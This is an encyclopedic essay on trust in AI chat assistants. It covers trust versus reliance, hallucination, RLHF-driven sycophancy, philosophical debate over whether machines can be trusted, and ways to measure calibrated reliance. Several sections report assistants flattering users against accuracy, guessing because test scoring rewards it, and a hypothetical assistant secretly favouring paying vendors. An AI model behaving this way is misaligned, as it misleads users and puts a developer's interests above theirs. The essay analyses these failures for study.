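# Warranted and misplaced trust in AI systems

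## What trust, reliance and reliability mean

Research on trust in AI systems covers when people are willing to depend on such systems and whether the systems deserve that trust. It grew out of older work on automation, such as autopilots and factory control systems. Much of it now concerns chat assistants, which are programs like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions typed in ordinary language. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a statistical model of text that a company has fitted to a very large body of writing. Its answers are often right, but the wrong ones usually read just as well, so a user can easily trust an assistant too much or, after a bad experience, too little.

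A man on warfarin, a drug that thins the blood, might ask an assistant whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The correct answer is that he should not without medical advice, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. If the assistant replies that an occasional tablet is fine and he takes one, the word "trust" could loosely describe his attitude to the assistant, his taking the tablet, or some quality of the assistant that he was counting on. These need separate names because each can change while the others stay the same.

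*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review from which much later work takes its definitions, treats trust as an attitude that leads to behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. The review defines trust as the expectation that the system will help with one's goals when one is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is the resulting behaviour of acting on the system's output. The question of trust hardly arises when someone asks for a limerick, because a bad one would do no harm.

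People can rely on a system they don't trust. A man in bad pain at midnight, with the pharmacy shut, might follow an assistant's answer while doubting it. People can also trust a system and still not use it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects reliance. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023), a survey of studies of user trust, cites an experiment in which operators left automation off when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. A pharmacist might think well of the assistant and still answer the warfarin question from memory. An experimenter who records only whether people followed advice has therefore measured reliance, and needs a separate measure of trust.

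Reliability is how often a system does a given task correctly under given conditions, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Trustworthiness is broader. Visser and colleagues define it as the property that justifies trust, and they divide it into ability, benevolence and integrity, following research on trust between people. Reliability covers only ability. For example, an assistant might get every drug interaction right but, when asked what to buy instead, always name the brand of a firm that pays its developer (the company that builds and runs it). That assistant is reliable on interactions but does not deserve trust on purchases. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, remark that benevolence and integrity fit software awkwardly, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust a machine or only rely on it. Even so, the developer has interests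 that may differ from the user's.

Trusting or not, and deserving it or not, gives four combinations:

| | The system deserves trust for the task | The system does not deserve it |
|---|---|---|
| The person trusts it | Warranted trust, provided the trust results from the trustworthiness | Misplaced trust |
| The person does not trust it | Undertrust | Justified distrust |

The first cell has a proviso because someone who trusts an accurate assistant for its tidy layout would also trust an inaccurate one with the same layout. The words "for the task" matter because the same assistant can belong in the left column for explaining what warfarin does and in the right column for checking a list of eight medicines.

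### Misuse and disuse

The two mismatches in the table correspond to two kinds of behaviour that engineers described long before chat assistants. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation misuse, and the neglect of useful automation disuse. They used a third term, abuse, for when managers and designers automate a job without regard to how the people left in it will perform. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In contrast, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits.

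Disuse often has a reasonable cause. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which multiply when designers ignore how rare the danger is. If a fault is present in one check out of a thousand, and the alarm sounds wrongly in one check out of a hundred, the operator hears about ten false alarms for every real one and learns to ignore them all. Users could come to ignore AI assistants' warnings in the same way. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 the medicine lists of 101 intensive-care patients in September 2025 and asked for serious interactions only. It produced 726 alerts. UpToDate, a rule-based checker that hospitals use, listed no interaction for 349 of them. UpToDate can miss interactions too, so some of the extra alerts may have been sound, but a doctor who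 received them all would have good reason to stop reading. ChatGPT-5 also missed 25 interactions for which UpToDate advised considering a change of treatment.

Lee and See's remedy was calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with what the system can do. They drew it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below. Calibration in this sense concerns the overall level of trust, and getting that level right is not enough. A user who correctly believes that an assistant gets nine in ten drug questions right still has to decide whether a particular answer is wrong. That takes discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones case by case. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) similarly argues that lowering trust across the board reduces overreliance only by reducing all reliance, good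 and bad, and that users need to be able to spot reasons not to rely on a system.

### How an assistant is made, and why it errs

Those reasons are hard to spot in chat assistants because of how developers build them. In pretraining, the developer fits a model to a vast collection of text, usually by having it predict each next word from the words before it. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any passage. In post-training, the developer then turns this model into an assistant that answers questions helpfully and declines some requests. This stage commonly includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the developer adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

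A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as if it were fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking a leading open model for Kalai's birthday in day-month format, but only if known. In three attempts, the model gave dates at or near 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all in the requested format, but his birthday is in autumn. A model can easily learn how birthdays are written, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other text, so it gives a wrong date in the correct format.

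Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on how often a model makes errors when generating text. Apart from some correction terms, this rate is at least about twice the error rate when the probabilities the model assigns to statements are used to sort a list of them, half valid and half false. For facts without any pattern, the sorting is wrong nearly half the time, so the model would generate errors nearly always. A related result is that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model can be expected to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. This holds even when the training text contains no errors.

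A model could avoid giving wrong answers by saying "I don't know", and post-training could teach it to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while a blank scores nothing. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore train them to guess.

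Omissions from the training text also matter. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, checked Wikipedia articles and medical abstracts on 574 drugs. Of the conditions sampled from a medical database, these texts mentioned 29 per cent of those a drug treats but only 16 per cent of those that make it dangerous. Language models showed the same imbalance. Accuracy on uses rose by 18.3 points from a very small model to one nearly thirty times larger, while accuracy on dangers rose by 5.0. All the models were small by current standards, and larger ones may have learned far more. But when the researchers supplied a passage stating the danger, the models used it as well as they used a stated benefit, which suggests that the problem is missing text rather than an inability to reason about risk.

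Human ratings introduce a different problem, sycophancy, which is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If the man writes that he has taken ibuprofen with his warfarin before and it was fine, a sycophantic assistant will reassure him. The common explanation is that raters like being agreed with. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

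That explanation now looks too simple. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large sets of human comparisons. In the set with the strongest effect, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points, and the most common result in all three was a tie. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right and agreeing was the proper response. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters on one open website favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while raters recruited across five countries leaned slightly against it.

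Even a slight preference for agreement in ratings can cause harm, because training strengthens whatever earns a higher score. A model rewarded for agreeing with correct users may learn to agree more generally. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process, in which comparisons produce a skewed scoring model and training on its scores makes the assistant agree more than before. The paper acknowledges that earlier evidence for this was mostly observational. Inappropriate agreement can also have causes other than ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised it by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models.

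### Why "is it reliable?" has no single answer

Engineers have long held that software is reliable only for a particular use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies this idea to assistants. A person's expected failure rate is the average of the system's failure rates on each kind of request, weighted by how often that person makes it. In an invented example, an assistant fails on 1 per cent of questions about two drugs and 20 per cent of questions about long medicine lists. Someone who asks about lists one time in twenty meets a failure in about 2 per cent of questions, while a carer who uses the same assistant but asks about lists half the time meets one in 10.5 per cent. A score on a public benchmark (a standard set of test questions) doesn't describe either person's failure rate unless the benchmark's mix of questions resembles that person's.

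Models' accuracy does differ between tasks. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that are now old or were already small. When asked which of two drugs interacts with a third, they were right 82 to 87 per cent of the time. When asked to find the one interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs, they were right 69 to 80 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the first task and under 17 per cent on the second, so the list results are arguably more impressive, but a patient with six prescriptions still faces the higher error rate. An accuracy figure also doesn't show what kind of errors a model makes. In *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), a test built from consumers' questions about common painkillers, eight models scored between 44.8 and 62.2 per cent. Models with similar scores made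 opposite errors, with some often approving doses over the limit and others rejecting permitted ones.

The wording of a question also affects a model's answer, but one study found the effect was small. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models the same trial abstracts and asked about a treatment in a positive form ("Does it work?") and a negative one ("Does it not work?"). The two answers agreed on the direction of the evidence 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent when the researchers asked the identical positive question twice. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from ordinary variation between runs, and the framing added about four points.

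Newer models are much better but still make mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 18 recent models on 136 sets of four closely related questions, all easy for people. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but the chance of getting all four versions right four times in a row averaged 85.8 per cent. Part of that drop is expected, because even a model that is right 99 per cent of the time would get sixteen independent tries all right only about 85 per cent of the time. The test also included only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user meets an error. The comparison with people matters more for trust. Models tended to do well on the kinds of question people found hard, such as logical deduction, but counting objects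 in a picture, which people found easy, was among the models' weakest areas. Users will therefore often be wrong if they assume that an assistant good at hard problems is reliable on easy ones.

The system itself also changes. On the same stringent measure, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7 per cent and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from 63.1 to 80.5 per cent when the researchers just let it reason for longer before answering. Updates do not always help. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* (2026) compares three chatbots' answers to 12 clinical scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini's answers changed in seven scenarios, Copilot's in five and ChatGPT's in four. Some of the new answers were closer to medical guidelines, but others were further away. Even a doctor who had tested one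 of these chatbots carefully in 2024 would have needed to test it again in 2025.

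## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

Trust in an AI system can be warranted or misplaced only if the system is the kind of thing a person can trust, and many philosophers deny that it is. They accept that people rely on software, and that some software deserves to be relied on, but they reserve trust for relations between people. On their view, trusting a chat assistant is the same sort of error as feeling grateful to a vending machine.

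The argument goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which set the terms for most later philosophical work on trust. Baier noticed that people can go on relying on others whom they no longer trust. If someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, for example, customers may have nowhere else to buy and may count on new security guards to deter anyone from doing it again. Before, they took it for granted that the people around them wished them no harm, but now they rely only on those people's fear of getting caught. Baier therefore described trust as reliance on another person's good will, which leaves the person who trusts open to harm if that good will ends.

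Trust and reliance differ in how people may fairly react when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never kept his hours for their sake. If he had promised to knock on their doors each morning and then slept in, they would have had a grievance.

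Trust may not require good will. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen recalls Onora O'Neill's example of a patient who trusts a doctor's professionalism without expecting any personal good will. Katherine Hawley, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* summarises, based trust on commitment instead. Suppose a woman regularly brings too much lunch to work, and a colleague comes to count on the leftovers. On a day when there are none, he goes hungry but has no grounds to complain, because she never undertook to feed him. He would have grounds if she had offered to share. Commitments can also be unspoken, and a doctor takes some on just by holding the job.

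Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applies three groups of trust theories to AI. Rational accounts treat trust as a prediction that someone will do what one hopes, whatever the motive. AI systems can meet this standard, but Ryan argues that it describes reliance rather than trust. If an employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions, they can predict his behaviour and depend on it but have no reason to trust him. Affective accounts, like Baier's, require good will, which Ryan holds that AI can't have because it feels nothing. Normative accounts require the trusted party to have an obligation to act and to deserve blame for failing, and software can't bear blame. Hatherley's *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020) also concludes that AI in medicine can be relied on but not trusted.

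The argument had a political target, the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission had set up. Metzinger, one of the group's 52 members, promptly attacked the title in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an article for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* add the worry that good, robust AI would make an unethical company or government more effective at behaving unethically. Metzinger suspected that the talk of trustworthy AI was really about developing markets.

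*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the reasoning in steps. To deserve trust, something must have the right motives, good will or moral obligations toward the person who trusts it. AI systems have none of these, so they can't deserve trust. A malicious person is untrustworthy, but on this argument an AI system is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Calling it either would be what philosophers call a category mistake, like calling the number seven red or blue.

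The premise about what AI systems lack is a factual claim that could stop being true. Zanotti and colleagues set that possibility aside as conjecture. Ryan restricts the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. An assistant that explains drug interactions, drafts letters and writes software isn't narrow. Ryan's reasons would still apply to it if it feels nothing and can't bear blame, but someone has to show separately that this is true of such assistants.

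Ryan's conclusion also implies, awkwardly, that all trust in AI is misplaced, however good the system. A patient who trusts an assistant that gets drug interactions right would be as mistaken as one who trusts an assistant that gets them wrong. Distinguishing between these patients requires either a looser sense of "trust" or a different word.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that people who trust an assistant really trust whoever built it. The objection doesn't rule this out, because companies and their staff have motives and can make commitments. Nguyen cites Sanford Goldberg's view that the betrayal someone feels when an iPhone fails is really aimed at the manufacturer. Ryan accepts that people can trust companies, but counts this as a point for the sceptics. An eBay user trusts the company to guard against scams, but only relies on its website and algorithms to work. Accepting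 this reply therefore means giving up the claim that people trust the assistant itself.

It also leaves out whether the system itself is reliable, which users need to know. Nguyen points out that a climber deciding whether to use an old rope learns little from the manufacturer's good intentions, because the rope's safety depends on how it has fared since it was made. A developer can likewise sincerely want an accurate assistant and still release one that invents birthdays. Developers often can't explain how their own machine-learning systems reach an answer.

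Nguyen's own reply is that there is more than one form of trust, and one of them requires no motives in the thing trusted. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without questioning whether it will do its job. Someone crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but doesn't trust it, because they examine it before each step. On a pavement they trust the ground and walk along thinking of other things. Nguyen analyses this attitude as a disposition to accept that the thing will work and a disposition to deflect doubts about it, though strong enough evidence can still raise doubts. A beginner on a climbing wall may know that modern ropes don't break in normal use and still worry. One training method turns this knowledge into trust by having climbers jump off repeatedly until falling bores them.

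People talk of being betrayed by things when they have made those things part of how they act. A collapsing bookshelf only annoys its owner, but failing steering or a failing memory provokes a sharper reaction. In a piece for the New Statesman (2021), Nguyen applies this idea to a shopping list he keeps with his spouse in Google Docs. He buys whatever is on it, so the document has the same standing as his own memory. Acting on the list without questioning it saves a great deal of effort, but it is also why Nguyen calls the arrangement dangerous.

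Nguyen's account is a weaker reply to the category-mistake argument than it first seems. Nguyen doesn't think objects deserve moral criticism, and he offers the unquestioning attitude as an addition to trust between people, not a replacement. Ryan could agree that people take this attitude toward software and call it habitual reliance, so part of the dispute is about the word "trust". Tallant also applies the word to objects, arguing that people really do trust ladders, and Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, describes a basic trust that comes before any justified belief and extends to objects and surroundings. Whichever word one prefers, there is a real psychological difference between a user who checks each of an assistant's answers and one who has stopped checking. Both may rely on the assistant, but a wrong answer is far more likely to hurt the one who has stopped.

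*Caveat Usor*, a short paper whose Latin title means "let the user beware", accepts that unquestioning trust in AI is possible and recommends pairing it with vigilance. A vigilant user is ready to start questioning the system when signs of malfunction appear, but doesn't go looking for faults. This advice is sensible for a climbing rope, which frays visibly, but harder to follow with a chat assistant, because users seldom see any sign that it is hallucinating.

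*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) offers a different reply, based on unpredictability. Philosophers often describe reliance as prediction from a past record, the way one relies on a lift or a clock. AI systems are opaque, learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and sometimes act in ways that neither the user nor the developer intended. People who depend on them therefore face the kind of uncertainty typical of trust, so "mere reliance" seems to describe their situation badly.

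The argument that uncertainty turns reliance into trust seems the weakest of the replies. Uncertainty may be necessary for trust, but it isn't enough. A sailor with a sputtering engine and no sail relies on the engine without knowing whether it will keep running, and that uncertainty doesn't give the engine motives. Zanotti and colleagues quote a definition of reliance as acting on the supposition that something will do what one needs, which easily fits AI assistants. Ryan lists vulnerability among the features of the rational account of trust, but still classes that account as reliance.

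Manzini and colleagues have a stronger argument when they point to users' experience. People often know they are dealing with a machine and still feel they trust it, which exposes them to misuse whether or not philosophers would call it trust. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, side with the sceptics but explain why the feeling is so common. A voice assistant does so many things that users can hardly say what they are relying on it for. Its makers design it to seem sociable, and it usually gives answers without sign of doubt.

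Zanotti and colleagues conclude that comparing definitions of trust won't settle whether AI can be trusted, since philosophers disagree even about which cases count as trust. They ask instead what the notion of trustworthy AI is useful for, and answer that it covers things accuracy leaves out, such as fairness, human oversight and respect for the user's autonomy. They propose a separate notion of trust for AI. Like trust between people, it requires reliability and something more, and it applies where one party is at risk. A sceptic could reply that people can demand fairness and oversight explicitly, without talking about trust. Still, someone who asks only whether an assistant is reliable may forget to ask whose interests it serves.

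### Competence and alignment

Manzini and colleagues build their account around that omission. All six worked at Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, so they were writing about their employer's kind of product. They meant assistants that act on a user's behalf, for example by booking travel. In 2024 they treated these assistants as still to come, but they are now in ordinary use.

On their account, a user may trust the assistant, its developer or both. Trust in either has two conditions, competence and alignment. Competence means having the skills to do what the user expects. Alignment means fitting the user's values and interests, and so covers both benevolence and integrity.

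| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | It can do the task, such as spotting a dangerous pair of drugs | It acts in line with the user's values and interests |
| The developer | The company knows how to build and test a capable, aligned assistant | The company has the motives and commitments to build an assistant that serves its users |

An assistant is unlikely to meet its two conditions unless the developer meets the other two, but each of the four can fail in its own way. Users may overrate an assistant's competence because of marketing, or underrate it because they last tried an older version. They may also overrate the developer's competence, for instance by assuming that a company selling a health assistant has consulted doctors.

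Failures of alignment are harder to notice. In one of the paper's examples, a user thinks of the assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit the user's tastes, but its developer designed it to favour flights and hotels from companies that have paid for access. Every booking may still go through correctly, so a test of accuracy would not reveal the problem.

Alignment can also fail by accident. A developer might train a medical assistant on a Reddit forum where non-experts swap advice, and the assistant might then give compelling but unsafe answers. Manzini and colleagues count this as misalignment, though a patient might call the assistant incompetent. Sycophancy shows the difference between alignment and competence more clearly, because a sycophantic assistant may be able to give the right answer but instead give the one the user hopes for.

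This account largely avoids the category mistake. An assistant counts as aligned if it acts in the user's interests, whether or not it has any good will. Motives and commitments are relevant only for the developer, and even Ryan allows that developers can have them. A sceptic could still say that the top row of the table describes a demanding kind of reliability, but most of the account would hold even if that were true.

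A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as the user's interest. The man with the sore back wants relief and reassurance, but he also wants to avoid bleeding. Manzini and colleagues leave open whose interests and values an assistant should serve, since a user's own may harm that user or other people. Until someone answers that question, two observers could disagree about whether an assistant deserves trust even if they agree about everything it does.

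Manzini and colleagues separate two senses in which trust can be justified: the user may have good evidence that the assistant deserves trust, or the assistant may actually deserve it. Either can hold without the other. A man might choose an assistant because independent tests found it excellent on drug interactions, not knowing that an update last night made it worse. His trust is reasonable given his evidence, but the assistant no longer deserves it. Someone who trusts an excellent assistant only for its tidy layout has the opposite problem, because the assistant deserves trust but the user has no good evidence that it does. Manzini and colleagues hold that what ultimately matters is whether the assistant deserves trust, but users can only go by their evidence, so the rest of the paper is about how to provide that evidence. Evidence that justifies trust only permits it, so someone who saw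 the same test results and still preferred to ask a pharmacist would not be making a mistake.

### Evidence at three levels

Users can see very little of this evidence because they have only a chat window, while the developer knows what it trained the assistant to do and which tests it ran. Manzini and colleagues therefore look for evidence at three levels: the assistant's design, the company's practices, and outside oversight.

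One proposal for the design of AI assistants is that developers should invest in safety and alignment research, test assistants throughout development, and monitor them after release. On this view, testing the model alone is too narrow, and developers should also study how people respond to it, because a confident tone or a friendly manner can lead people to trust an assistant more than is warranted. But a warm AI tutor may help a child persist with calculus without giving the child false beliefs about what the tutor can do.

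Good design isn't enough, because large models can behave in unforeseen ways and developers can't anticipate everything users will ask until very many people are using the product. Developers also hold intimate information about their users, and no feature of the model determines what a company will do with it. Evidence about the company therefore matters. It could include published principles, internal review bodies, a public framework for managing risks, and testing teams independent of the people building the assistant. The most useful evidence consists of claims precise enough for others to check and find false, such as a stated error rate on a named test rather than a general assurance like "We take safety seriously."

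Companies can still fall short of the commitments they publish. Manzini and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal and the tobacco firms that misled customers about smoking. Developers' commercial goals may conflict with users' interests, and developers sometimes have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A company can also improve its reputation by signing a set of principles and suffer little for ignoring them. Outside bodies such as regulators, auditors and standards organisations can check whether internal procedures work, hold companies to account, and give users a way to seek redress.

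The more of this evidence users have, the less they need to trust an AI system, if trust means depending on someone while unsure how things will turn out. Some philosophers use the word "confidence" for dependence that rests on outside guarantees. A patient meeting a surgeon for the first time knows nothing about the surgeon's character, but knows that there are medical licences, hospital rules and courts. Manzini and colleagues suggest that guarantees are the better basis for dependence when users can't judge the other party's motives, and especially when their interests may conflict. Both conditions apply to commercial AI assistants.

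Ryan and Metzinger could accept most of this, since a user with good guarantees can rely on the assistant without trusting it. But guarantees don't remove the need for trust altogether. Most users will never read a technical report on a model, and much of that documentation is meant for regulators and specialists. Users depend on someone else to read it for them, so they have to trust the auditor instead of the developer. Manzini and colleagues also accept that, with systems this complex, documents can only be a sign of trustworthiness, not proof.

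### Who answers for a failure

The dispute matters most when something has gone wrong. If people can only rely on AI, then a user who feels betrayed has a complaint against the company, not the machine. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis describe an American couple who sued Google, not the Google Maps app, after the app took them through a dangerous neighbourhood where attackers injured and robbed them. Manzini and colleagues are willing to speak of trust in assistants, but they agree on this point. They write "betrayed" in quotation marks because an AI system can't truly betray anyone.

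Freiman, one of the sceptics, warns in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) that talk of trustworthy machines may assign responsibility to things that can't bear it. Ryan gives the example of a carmaker that denies responsibility for a crash because the car's AI made the decision. Some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly be blamed when a system learns and acts in ways its designers don't control. Ryan answers that companies already have a duty to make sure their products don't cause harm, even when those products act independently.

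On Hawley's view, whether a harmful answer is a betrayal by the developer depends on what the developer had committed itself to. Suppose the man on warfarin takes the ibuprofen on his assistant's advice and bleeds. If the developer had advertised the assistant as safe for checking medicines but never tested it for that, he has a strong complaint. If it had tested the assistant carefully, published the error rate and told users to check with a pharmacist, perhaps no one betrayed him, even though his injury is the same.

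A user may also struggle to find out which company to blame, because one firm often builds the model and another turns it into an assistant. Manzini and colleagues note that the model's developer may be unable to foresee every use, while the firm that offers the assistant may have no access to the model's workings. Each firm can blame the other, and neither may accept responsibility for a user's valid complaint.

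## How warranted trust is defined and measured

Hawley's idea that trust depends on a commitment also underlies a testable definition of warranted trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) argues that people always trust an AI system with something in particular, which it calls a contract. A contract might be to get drug interactions right or to keep what a user types private. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the system with that contract if they believe it can keep it and accept the risk that it can't.

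The contract has to be specific, because an overall figure can hide where a model is reliable. If a credit-scoring model is right only half the time, it is no better than a coin toss overall. But a loan officer can still trust it with salaried applicants if an explanation shows that it is usually right about them and usually wrong about self-employed ones.

Trust is warranted, on this definition, if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is to imagine changing the system's ability to keep the contract and ask whether the trust would change too. Trust based on an assistant's tidy layout fails this test, even though good layouts and accurate models often go together because companies with large budgets can afford both. Such trust is unwarranted even while the assistant is accurate, but it becomes misplaced only if the accuracy drops. Distrust is likewise warranted if the system's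 failings cause it.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways an AI system's trustworthiness can cause users to trust it. In the first, users understand how the system reached its answer and recognise the reasoning as sound. A chat assistant's own explanation helps only if it accurately describes how the assistant reached the answer, and users can't see whether it does. In the second, users lack that understanding and need outside evidence, such as an expert's opinion, a track record or test results. Test results count only if the test questions resemble the ones the user will ask.

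To apply the definition, researchers measure people's trust, make the system better or worse, and measure the trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

The result depends on how long the researchers wait and what people can see in the meantime. The man who chose his assistant because of independent tests doesn't know that last night's update made it worse. His trust will probably fall when the next test results come out, so it does depend on trustworthiness, but an experiment lasting an hour would record no change. The experiment also detects only whether trust changes, not whether it is still too high. Someone who thinks an assistant is right 95 per cent of the time when the true figure is 80, and 75 per cent when it is 60, lowers their estimate by the right amount but overestimates the assistant by 15 points both times.

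### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is about how closely a user's level of trust matches the system's trustworthiness. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a system for tracking trust during use, subtracts an estimate of the assistant's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust. A difference above a chosen threshold counts as overtrust, and designers can lower the threshold for riskier tasks. The subtraction makes sense only if both numbers are on the same scale. It is hard to say, for example, whether a trust rating of 5 out of 7 is too high for an assistant that is right 80 per cent of the time.

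Asking people for probabilities avoids this problem. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people read a model's answers and estimate the chance that each was right. The researchers grouped the answers by stated confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident in 40 answers, 70 per cent of which are right, and 60 per cent confident in 60 others, 60 per cent of which are right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the weighted average is 8 points.

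A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence does not discriminate between correct and incorrect answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 60 per cent confidence to everything and is right 60 per cent of the time. Users cannot tell from its confidence which answers to reject.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that confidence was higher in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Steyvers and colleagues tested three models that are now old. The models' internal probabilities for their answers had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while the confidence of people who read the models' explanations had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60. The internal probabilities contained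 information about likely errors that the explanations didn't convey.

Showing users a model's confidence would be of limited help. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25 per cent error rate and an AUC of 0.71. The model could reduce its error rate to 5 per cent by withholding its least confident answers, but it would also have to withhold 52 per cent of its correct ones. Developers also publish little about calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviews public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and finds no calibration figures in any of them.

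### The best possible use of the same advice

Calibration error and AUC describe people's beliefs but don't measure how much people lose by acting on them. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure that loss by comparing a real user with an ideal one. The ideal user sees the same question and advice, along with the real user's first answer, knows how often the advice and the first answer are each right in cases of that kind, and picks whichever is right more often.

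Suppose a pharmacy student answers 100 questions with the help of an AI assistant, 75 about pairs of drugs and 25 about long medicine lists. The assistant is right on 90 per cent of the pairs and 50 per cent of the lists, while the student alone is right on 70 per cent of both. She gets 80 questions right if she always accepts the assistant's answer and 70 if she always ignores it. Guo and colleagues call the higher score, 80, the rational baseline, the most that anyone can score with a single policy for all questions. If she accepts the assistant's answers on pairs and decides alone on lists, she gets 67.5 plus 17.5, or 85, which is the rational benchmark. A student who correctly believes that the assistant is right 80 per cent of the time, and therefore always accepts its answers, is perfectly calibrated but still scores five below the benchmark.

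Suppose the assistant's accuracy falls to 40 per cent on both kinds of question. A student who accepts every answer because the tone is friendly gets 40 right, while one whose trust depends on the assistant's accuracy goes back to working alone and gets 70. Before the fall, both may have accepted everything and scored 80, in which case their scores would not have shown whose trust was warranted. An evaluator has to change the assistant to find out, as Jacovi and colleagues propose.

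Guo and colleagues divide a user's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Reliance loss comes from accepting too many or too few answers. To find it, they work out how well the ideal user would do if forced to accept as many answers as the real user did, and subtract this from the benchmark. Discrimination loss is the rest of the shortfall, and comes from misjudging which answers to accept.

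| What the student does | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts on pairs, decides alone on lists | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 5 | 0 |
| Accepts 75 answers picked at random | 77.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Decides alone on everything | 70 | 15 | 0 |

The table slightly simplifies the method of Guo and colleagues, who count only questions where the user and the system disagree, since otherwise nobody can tell whose answer the user followed. They also divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark. The student in the third row accepts the right number of answers but would have done better to accept them all. The zero in the second row could mislead, because that student has no discrimination loss only because she accepts every answer, and she may have no idea which questions the assistant tends to get wrong.

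Separating how often people accept an AI's answers from which answers they accept can change the conclusion drawn from an experiment. In one experiment, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help and accepted its answers too often. The original researchers suspected that this was why explanations hadn't improved results. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that accepting too often lowered performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting answers on the wrong questions, so teaching people the AI's average accuracy would hardly have helped.

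The benchmark is hard to calculate outside invented examples because real questions seldom repeat. Researchers can't observe how often an assistant is right on exactly a given kind of question, so Guo and colleagues can only give upper and lower estimates. Their model also allows only two choices, the user's answer or the system's, whereas people who talk to an assistant often end up with an answer that combines the two.

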